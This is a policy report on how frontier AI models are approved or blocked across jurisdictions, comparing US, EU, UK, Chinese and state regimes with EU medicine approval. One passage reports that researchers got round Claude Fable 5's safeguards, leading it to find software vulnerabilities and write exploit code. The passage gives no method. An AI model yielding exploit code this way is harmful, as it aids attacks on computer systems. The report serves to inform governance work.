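# Approving frontier AI models across several jurisdictions: central clearance, national decisions, regulators' silence and recognition of safety evaluations

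## What it means to approve an AI model for release

Developers of the most capable AI systems usually want to offer them in many countries at once, each with its own laws and view of the risks. Medicines, pesticides and aircraft raise a similar problem, and governments have long required approval for them, which means a product cannot lawfully go on sale until a public authority decides to allow it. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some developers have argued over whether the most capable AI models should need approval too. The question is harder to settle when several governments each have a claim to decide.

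### Which models, and which kinds of release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, translate, answer questions about chemistry and do many other things that nobody listed in advance. A model stops being a frontier model as better ones arrive.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier AI models as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition uses "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. It excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones such as a model that searches for toxic compounds. The paper acknowledges that this wording is too imprecise for a regulation.

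Lawmakers have tended to set thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk above 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Such a threshold is easy to state, but it becomes outdated because capable models fall below it as methods improve. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed American licensing proposal, gives the example of Gopher, the best model of 2021, which a model one-fortieth of its size outperformed by late 2023. Size and training computation are different quantities, but any fixed threshold has the same problem.

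"Release" also covers several rather different acts. In internal use, the developer runs the model itself and outsiders get no access. This blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it, as Anderljung and colleagues point out. Staff may work with a model well before launch, and a company could keep one private for good and sell only what it produces. Release to selected partners extends access to a chosen group of customers or researchers. In hosted public access, anyone can use the model through a website or a programming interface while the model stays on computers that the developer controls. The developer can then tighten safeguards, cut off a user or turn the whole thing off. Access to two models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, stopped on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and resumed on 1 July, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would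 let Washington block?*

The last form is publication of the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the file has the model, and once a developer has put the weights online, nobody can recall them. A limited release can also turn into publication by accident. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week users had posted the file on several websites.

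### A finding, a decision and a power to stop

An evaluation uses one or more tests to find out what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Approval is a decision, and it requires a judgment that tests can't provide about how much risk is acceptable and in return for what benefits.

Anderljung and colleagues separated assessing a model's risk from deciding what to do about it in their draft safety standards. Assessors would first assign the model to a risk class, and a published protocol would then specify what follows from that class.

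- If the assessors find no severe risk, the model faces no extra restrictions.
- If the result is inconclusive, the developer limits the transfer of weights and watches the model closely, perhaps for a year.
- If the model has severe risks but also safe uses, the developer adds guardrails such as identity checks on customers.
- If nobody can mitigate the severe risks with high confidence, the developer does not deploy the model.

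Two regulators could agree on every test result and still part ways at the second step.

A government can also test a model without deciding whether it may be released. Under the US executive order of June 2026, the government asks developers for up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

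*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto, where the regulator uses the test data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The testing and the veto strengthen each other. A drug company that needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs more tests than it otherwise would, and runs them the way the agency wants. A firm that is always developing new products also has reason to keep the agency's good opinion.

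Prior approval also differs from a power to withdraw a model later. Under prior approval, the developer has to make the case for a model and keep it off the market until it is approved. With a withdrawal power, release is lawful from the start, and the government has to find grounds for stopping it. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would create a withdrawal power. According to The News, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model, but only over an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people.

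*Certified Safe* argues that a regulator that can force recalls is an approval regulator "in all but name", because it has de facto control over what reaches the market. That seems right for a regulator that can act quickly, on its own judgment, against a hosted model. The argument is much less convincing where the legal test is as demanding as the one in Anthropic's draft, and it fails for models whose weights have been published.

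### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator that decides on imperfect evidence will make two kinds of mistakes. It will sometimes allow a model it should have stopped (a false approval), and sometimes stop a model it should have allowed or delay it for longer than the risk warranted (a false refusal).

Anderljung and colleagues imagine an assistant that can help create new vaccines but, without strong safeguards, can also predict which pathogens would escape the immunity that vaccines give. A regulator that refuses it outright loses the help with vaccines, while one that approves it with safeguards that turn out to be weak gives users access to the predictions about pathogens. A stricter standard of proof makes mistaken approvals less likely but mistaken refusals more likely, and only better evidence reduces both.

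Whether a false approval can be reversed depends on the form of release. The developer can switch off a hosted model, though harm may already have happened, but it cannot switch off copies of published weights. A false refusal can usually be corrected later, with only time lost. It would therefore be reasonable to want more evidence before allowing a developer to publish a model's weights than before allowing it to offer the same model as a hosted service.

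### Model M and three states

Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model, M, and wants to offer it as a hosted service in three states that share a central body. The developer submits M to the central body and to each state. The developer is based in State A, which has its own evaluators. State B has a regulator but no evaluators. State C has evaluators and a stricter law than the other two.

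**Who decides?** The central body may clear M for everyone, or it may only give advice. If it clears M, someone has to settle whether C can still refuse M under its stricter law and, if so, on what grounds.

If B's regulator has 90 days to decide and does not answer in that time, the law might treat its silence as approval, as refusal, or as having no legal effect. The developer will want to know which applies before setting a launch date.

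**Whose tests count?** A's evaluators are closest to the developer and may well know M best, but A also has an interest in the developer's success. B cannot test M, so it must use someone else's findings. It can adopt them as its own (recognition) or weigh them and decide for itself (reliance). C can repeat the tests, but this takes time and gives another set of people access to M.

The answers affect one another. If B automatically adopts A's findings and treats silence as approval, a mistake by A's evaluators could put M on the market in B without anyone in B having examined the model. If A later lets the developer publish M's weights, C's refusal does little to protect people in C, since anyone there can download the weights.

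### Early proposals

The comparison with drug approval dates back at least to 2017, when the legal scholar Andrew Tutt published "An FDA for Algorithms". The idea reached a wide audience in May 2023, at a US Senate hearing where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported licensing. At the same hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus put a review like the FDA's first on his list of suggestions, as he recalls in *When dreams for AI sanity come true*.

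*Frontier AI Regulation* followed that summer. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anderljung and colleagues argued for regulation because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a deployed model can fail, and models spread quickly once they exist. Licensing was the most stringent remedy they considered. They thought it warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and possibly excessive for the models of 2023. Under a licensing regime, a developer would need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and perhaps another to develop one, since thieves can take the weights before any launch.

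A year later, *Certified Safe* turned the idea into a procedure modeled on type certification, which the US Federal Aviation Administration uses to approve new aircraft designs. The regulator in the paper is a hypothetical agency inside the Department of Energy. The steps are as follows.

1. A developer that plans to train a model above a set threshold of computation applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model, forecasts how its capabilities will progress and shows that its security measures are in place.
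2. During training, which the agency monitors, the two sides write a "certification basis". The agency lists what the model must satisfy before deployment, and the developer plans an experiment for each item.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the agency checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the agency issues a document that sets out the lawful conditions of deployment and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

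By the proposal's own account, nobody yet knew how to write a complete list of requirements, or which experiments would prove that a model met them. A firm could also secretly deploy a model internally, or deploy a different model from the one the agency had certified.

The schematic did not become American policy. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, likened a planned framework to the FDA. But *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that a leaked draft of the order expressly said it should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. Calls for FDA-style approval have continued. *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports one by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in October 2026.

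### Why drug-style approval fits poorly, and what survives

Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell base their objections on doubts that frontier AI meets the conditions drug approval depends on. A drug is an identifiable product, made by identifiable firms, and there are known ways to measure its risks. The regulator can see that the tests took place, and a company would struggle to sell a new medicine in secret.

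The first difficulty is that AI models keep changing. A drug's molecule stays the same, so the experience of thousands of patients is evidence about one product. Customers and developers often alter AI models, by further training or by connecting them to other software, in ways that can change the risk. If a company in state B retrains M on its own data, it is unclear whether B is still dealing with the model that the central body cleared. A power to withdraw models would raise the same question, so this is not really an argument for choosing approval over withdrawal, or the reverse. The question has also been hard to settle. In July 2026 the US government was close to finishing its voluntary review framework while the meaning of "frontier model" was still unclear, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026).

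The harms of frontier AI are more uncertain than those of drugs. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, and for a harm such as liver damage they have decades of data and trials large enough to estimate its probability. With frontier AI, people may be unable to assign probabilities to the harms they can name, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, to the stress tests that financial regulators run. Stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better under test than in use.

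The risks of AI models also spread differently from those of drugs. A failed drug poses little danger on the shelf, but someone can steal an unreleased model or build a similar one. Developers can also move to countries with lighter rules, and harm that starts in one country can spread to others. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common minimum rules across countries matter far more for AI than for medicines.

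They also worry about enforcement, which has a patchy record for drugs. For medicines that the FDA approved in 2008, companies had after five years fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies. They conclude that the greatest obstacles are enforceability and the mismatch between AI evaluations and drug trials, which have large samples and well-defined risks.

They say that none of this is "an impossibility result". Some of the missing conditions could arise on their own. Training a frontier model takes so much money and computing power that the number of developers may stay small, and data centre owners may be able to see a large training run that its developer has not reported. Other conditions have to be built, and the FDA's history suggests how. The US began in 1906 with only the power to inspect drugs and remove them once they were on sale. It added review before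 sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, both after crises and both relying on advances in pharmacology and statistics. On this view, registration, incident reports and better evaluations are worth having now, partly because regulators can learn from them what an approval decision would need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches such a path for training runs, from advance notice to government, to mandatory risk assessments, and then to approval by a regulator.

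Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a gradual approach has a weakness. If the worst harms come early, they may be irreversible, which is a reason to start with strict rules. They also note that countries learn from one another by trying different rules, and that some of this learning is lost when all of them adopt the same ones. Different rules don't always lower standards, either. European drug regulation was laxer than American regulation for a long time, and Europe moved towards the stricter model.

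## Who can stop or delay a frontier model's release today

No standing law in the United States, the European Union or Britain makes a developer wait for a regulator's permission before releasing a frontier model. China comes closer, because a service for the Chinese public first needs a security assessment and a filing. But governments can interfere with a release in other ways. The US government did so in June 2026, three days after a launch and ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI.

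### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Its section on frontier models gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a benchmark and a voluntary framework (Federal Register, 2026).

The classified benchmark measures how good a model is at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers therefore can't look up the threshold, whereas the EU publishes its criteria (Cooley, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, 2026). The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen would fall outside it.

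Under the framework a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, although press reports often describe them as a period before public launch. If a company gives a model to selected firms a month before releasing it publicly, the government could see it two months before the public does.

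The order does not require the developer to wait for a result, and it does not say what the government may do if it finds a problem. It states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. A closing clause says the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose review ran past day 30 could not rely on the order in court.

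Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI already gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order added the NSA's designation and a government role in choosing the first users.

The 30 days were a compromise. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Trump said he called off a first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed version as nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May.

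### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defending computer systems. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had both helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

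At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Sources differ on how long this lasted because they count different things. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) settles the dates:

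- 12 June: the controls take effect and all users lose access.
- 26 June: the government allows a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- 30 June: the government lifts the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Anthropic restores access.

The controls were in force for 18 days (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and ordinary customers were without Fable 5 for 19 days (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). About 100 organisations got Mythos 5 back early. The order also affected the NSA, which had been using Mythos (Nextgov, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026).

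The directive gave no specific reason. Anthropic says it followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small and much older Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit.

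If that is right, the evidence did not set Fable 5 apart from models that anyone could already use, and the suspension was a false refusal. But the tests are Anthropic's own, the company had an obvious interest in the result, and the government has not published its own account. Officials may also have worried more about future bypasses than about this one. Fortune (2026) interpreted the continued block on Fable 5, after the partial clearance of Mythos, as a sign that officials were wary of making the underlying technology broadly available even with added limits.

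Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The legal basis for this was weak. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses in listed countries such as Russia and China, yet the letter applied to all foreign nationals and named no such use. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

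Even if the models were controlled technology, it isn't clear that anyone had exported them. US rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the weights or source code. In 2016 the department explained that potential access alone does not count as release.

The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that this is probably not enough. The rules already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source.

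The law firm Mayer Brown writes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that a worldwide requirement of this kind had no precedent. The firm reports that a customer with employees in Canada asked a court to strike down the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. It also warns that the precedent could apply to many other developers if the Commerce Department can treat models as controlled technology and regulate remote access to them.

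For model M from the first section, the episode means that State A, where the developer is based, can cut off users in B and C, even if B's regulator has examined and approved M. Any country that allows a hosted model can lose access to it if the developer's home government stops the developer from serving it.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 was partially cleared, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. It had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. OpenAI said it was starting with a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and that it had told officials which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch.

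OpenAI cooperated but objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. It called its cooperation a short-term step towards a repeatable procedure (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The broad release came on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), after a 13-day delay that no legal order required.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

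The agencies met their 60-day deadline. An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still confidential in September. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say that one had taken place. Altman did say that OpenAI had submitted a later model, Astra, and called the process "productive".

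The few known details of the contents come from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, says that the review covers only closed models and that the company's own employees can make only limited use of a model during the 30 days. This account is second-hand and deserves caution, but if it is accurate, the review leaves out models with published weights, whose release is the hardest to reverse.

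De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. But she objects that a developer can't tell in advance whether a model is covered, when the clock starts, what would justify an extension or how to contest an adverse finding. She also notes that the government published no criteria for the roughly 100 organisations with early access. Export control offers a precedent for clearer rules. For decades it has used public thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption, while the government's methods of assessment stayed secret.

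Secrecy also favours those who have seen the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies had read them and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A Semafor columnist partly defends the secrecy. He or she thinks that there is not yet much of a safety test to hide, and that the review mainly gives the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the time limits and the grounds for a delay need to be secret.

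### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The next federal step put the work on the companies. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI). As Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* describes it, each company agreed to:

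- control and monitor its models during training and deployment;
- have an internal team check those controls;
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- set up an independent board committee to receive the reports.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It gives the government no say over any release.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risk and began planning a system for developers to report breaches and jailbreaks (ways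 around a model's safeguards), but it discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The task force met the companies on 3 December. They agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees should also meet by then to review compliance (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). An auditor hired under the accord reports to the company that pays it and can't stop a launch, though it may well find problems.

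### Does this amount to licensing?

The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues that the administration now decides, without a statute, what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may have it. The think tank concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime and bases its argument on the sequence of events. The government pulled Anthropic's models on 12 June. Two weeks later OpenAI gave up an open launch at the government's request, then went ahead in July after news that the administration had given it "the green light". The think tank argues that, after the Anthropic case, no developer can treat such a request as optional.

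Officials have sometimes used the language of approval. In a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain partners to use Mythos 5. He also said publicly that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to evaluate and approve the models, 9to5Mac reports.

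Cooley, however, reads the order as imposing neither licensing nor preclearance, and the order's disclaimer is hard to read any other way. De Mooy adds that an executive order can't create a licensing regime unless a statute already grants the power. A developer that ignored the framework would break no rule. The think tank's claim about motive is an inference. OpenAI said it cooperated because that offered the strongest path to a broad release, which is compatible with fear of an export order but doesn't prove it.

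The United States does not generally require approval for frontier models, so OpenAI could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. For 18 days, however, Fable 5 needed a government licence before any foreigner could use it, which in practice meant that nobody could. That requirement applied to one company and came after the launch, so it worked as a power to withdraw a model already released.

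The June directive was quick, rested on the government's own judgment and applied to hosted models, so it comes close to the recall power that *Certified Safe* equates with approval. The charge of de facto licensing therefore has considerable merit, at least for hosted American models and as long as companies believe the government would do the same again. A court ruling that prompts and answers are not exports would weaken that belief.

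Even "licensing" may be too generous a term for this arrangement, because a licence usually has conditions that an applicant can read and gives its holder some security. Anthropic let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch and still lost the model. The Center for American Progress and Anthropic object mostly to the absence of rules. Both think the government should be able to block or restrict a dangerous model, but under a statute with a fair and open process.

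### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has written rules, but they let a developer release a model without prior approval. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after learning that it will. The Act ties that condition to training computation, which a developer usually knows in advance, so the Commission can learn of a model months before its release. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument.

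The Act then requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice of July 2025 is one way to show compliance. A company that signs its safety chapter sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. A developer acting in good faith may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, so the AI Office may see the full report only after Europeans have begun to use the model.

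The developer judges whether the risk is acceptable. It does not need an answer from the AI Office to launch the model, so the Office's silence neither permits nor prevents the launch.

The Commission's powers come afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce these duties in several ways:

- It can demand documents.
- It can evaluate a model, through a programming interface or by inspecting the source code, and may appoint outside experts to do so. It may use this power when documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel.
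- It can require a developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.
- It can require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

A developer that refuses access or ignores a required measure faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Only the Commission has these powers, but a national authority worried about a model can ask it to act.

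The European route is slower than the American directive and far more predictable. The law names the grounds for a restriction in advance, and the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the developer before it imposes one. In Europe, a bypass like the one in Amazon's report might have led to a request for documents or an evaluation. It is less clear whether the Commission could act within days in an emergency.

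### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, has no statutory power to demand access to a model or delay its release. It tests models when developers choose to give it access, often before launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Its influence comes from the quality of its findings and from developers' wish to keep working with it. A regulator with legal powers could use those findings, but Britain has not given any regulator the job of approving models.

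China's main rule is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. A provider whose public-facing service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers general chatbots. The provider prepares the assessment and submits it through the regulator's provincial office.

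This is formally a filing, not a licence, and the general rules on algorithms from 2022 let a provider file up to ten working days after a service begins. For generative AI, however, the filing works much like prior approval, because officials have examined applications and tested services themselves, and companies have waited for the filing to go through before opening to the public. The regulator can also order a provider to suspend a service, and it can have other bodies take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules.

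China has the strictest pre-release check among these jurisdictions, but it mostly concerns content. Technical guidance from 2024 lists 31 risks, many of them about political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for at least 90% of a sample of answers to be acceptable. A model could pass that test and still be very good at breaking into computer systems, so another country would learn little from a Chinese filing about whether M could help with a cyberattack. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop models without offering a service to the public in China, so they do not cover internal use.

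### American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law, and no state official reviews a model before its release. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, by the time they deploy a new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, which most other regimes don't cover. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

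New York came closer to restricting releases. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would still have made the initial judgment about that risk, and the attorney general could have sued. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has its own measure on frontier developers, SB 315.

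These state duties are under some federal pressure. The June order builds on a December 2025 order about overriding state AI laws, as Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) explains.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What the developer submits, and to whom | When | What the authority can do | Must release wait for permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
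| US: Executive Order 14409 | Access to a covered model, to federal agencies; voluntary | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Test the model and help choose its first users | No |
| US: export controls, as used in June 2026 | Nothing in advance; an application if the Commerce Department imposes a licence requirement | At any time, including after launch | Bar foreign nationals' access; legal basis disputed | Only once a requirement is in force |
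| US: White House Accord | No submission for each release; companies set up internal controls and outside audits | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Nothing legally enforceable | No |
| European Union | Notification to the Commission; a model report to the AI Office from signatories of the Code's safety chapter | Within two weeks of meeting the systemic-risk condition; by market launch, with a short extension possible | Demand documents, evaluate, require safeguards, restrict, withdraw, recall and fine | No |
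| United Kingdom | Access for the AI Security Institute, by agreement | Often before launch | Test and report findings | No |
| China | Security assessment and algorithm filing, to the Cyberspace Administration | Before public launch | Hold up the filing, suspend a service, act against foreign services | In practice yes, for public services |
| California, SB 53 | Published framework and model report; incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Model report by deployment; incidents within 15 days | Seek civil penalties | No |
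| New York, RAISE Act | Disclosures close to California's; incident reports to the state | From 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Seek civil penalties | No |

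## How medicines, clinical trials, crops and pesticides combine central and national decisions

The AI rules in force in 2026 barely address how several states can share one approval. The European Union has had to work this out for other risky products, because goods move freely among its member states while each state keeps its own regulators, health budget and farm policy. Its arrangements for medicines, drug trials, genetically modified crops and pesticides differ in how much a central body decides, when a state may refuse, and what happens when states can't agree.

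### Medicines with one approval for the whole Union

Some medicines, including biotechnology products and new cancer drugs, can reach the EU market only through the centralised procedure. A company may also choose this route for other medicines with a new active substance or a significant innovation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) sets out the steps:

1. The company applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), where a scientific committee has 210 days to give an opinion, or 150 if it accepts a request for accelerated assessment. The clock stops while the company answers the committee's questions.
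2. A company that disagrees with the opinion has 15 days to ask for a re-examination. Once it has submitted its reasons, the committee has 60 days to look again.
3. The European Commission drafts a decision within 15 days of receiving the opinion. If the draft departs from the opinion, the Commission must explain why in detail.
4. Member states normally have 22 days to comment in writing. If a comment raises an important new scientific question, the application goes back to EMA.
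5. A standing committee of member states votes on the draft, and the Commission takes the final decision within 15 days.

The vote needs a qualified majority of at least 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If there is no such majority either for or against a draft, even in an appeal committee, the Commission may adopt the draft itself. The same rule applies to GM crops and to the active ingredients of pesticides, where the states have deadlocked much more often.

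A central approval is valid throughout the Union, and a refusal bans the medicine everywhere. A state cannot refuse a centrally approved medicine just because its own experts read the trial data differently. Each state still sets prices and decides what its health system will pay for. National bans on abortion drugs, contraceptives or products made from certain types of cells also remain in force after central approval. National authorities license the factories on their territory, normally within 90 days, under the rules published by EUR-Lex (2019).

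A health service can keep an expensive medicine from most patients by refusing to pay for it, without making any judgement about its safety.

Under a separate emergency power, a state may suspend the use of an approved medicine on its territory when urgent action is essential to protect health or the environment. It must give its reasons to the Commission and EMA by the next working day, and the Commission must immediately start a review. The suspension can stay in place until the Commission makes a final decision.

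The whole procedure took 421 days on average in 2025, down from 434 the year before, and 209 days for medicines under accelerated assessment, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*. EMA may take up to 210 days and the Commission up to 67. Even if both used all their time, about 144 days of the 421 would remain, and most of those were presumably clock stops while companies answered questions.

Refusals are uncommon. Figures from EMA (2026) show 291 positive and 19 negative first opinions between 2023 and 2025. Companies withdrew another 38 applications before the committee gave an opinion, so failed applications ended in withdrawal twice as often as in a negative opinion. In 2025 the usual reason for withdrawing was insufficient data. Companies asked for 18 re-examinations over the three years, and four opinions changed from negative to positive.

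These numbers cover disagreements between companies and EMA. Readers can learn little from them about disagreements among states, which mostly take place inside the scientific committee and the standing committee.

### Medicines that one state assesses for others

National regulators approve most generic medicines. In the mutual recognition procedure, one state has already approved the medicine and the company asks others to recognise that approval. The decentralised procedure is for medicines that no state has approved yet. The company applies in several states at once, and one of them, the reference state, has 120 days to draft an assessment.

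In both procedures the other states have 90 days to accept the assessment and then 30 days to issue their own approvals. An undisputed decentralised application should take about 240 days, plus any clock stops.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), a state may object only on the ground of a potential serious risk to public health, and it must give detailed reasons to the company and the other states involved. The directive doesn't define this phrase, but the Commission's *Guideline on the definition of a potential serious risk to public health* (2006) requires a significant probability that a serious hazard from the medicine, in its proposed use, will affect public health. "Serious" covers death, threats to life, hospital stays, lasting disability and birth defects.

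The test covers more than dangerous products, because the state has to weigh the risk against the benefit. Weak evidence that a medicine works can count as a serious risk. So can missing proof that a generic behaves in the body like the original, production controls that can't rule out a major defect, or a leaflet that would mislead patients.

To object at this stage, a state must show why the assessment poses a serious risk. Showing that it could have written a better one is not enough. A difference in national administrative or scientific requirements does not justify an objection on its own, and neither does an internal national policy. A departure from the EU's shared scientific guidelines doesn't automatically justify one either. The objecting state can rely on its local knowledge of the substance, including facts missing from the company's file.

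An objection goes first to a coordination group with one representative from each state, where the states involved have 60 days to agree. Their agreement must be unanimous, although the directive generally lets the group decide by majority when consensus fails. If even one state holds out, the case goes to EMA's scientific committee for an opinion, normally within another 60 days, and the Commission then takes a decision that binds every state involved. States that had already accepted the assessment may approve the medicine in the meantime.

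A state therefore cannot keep the medicine out just by objecting. If it loses the arbitration, it has to approve the medicine. If it wins, the reference state may have to withdraw or change an approval it has already given. This gives national regulators a good reason not to object over small points.

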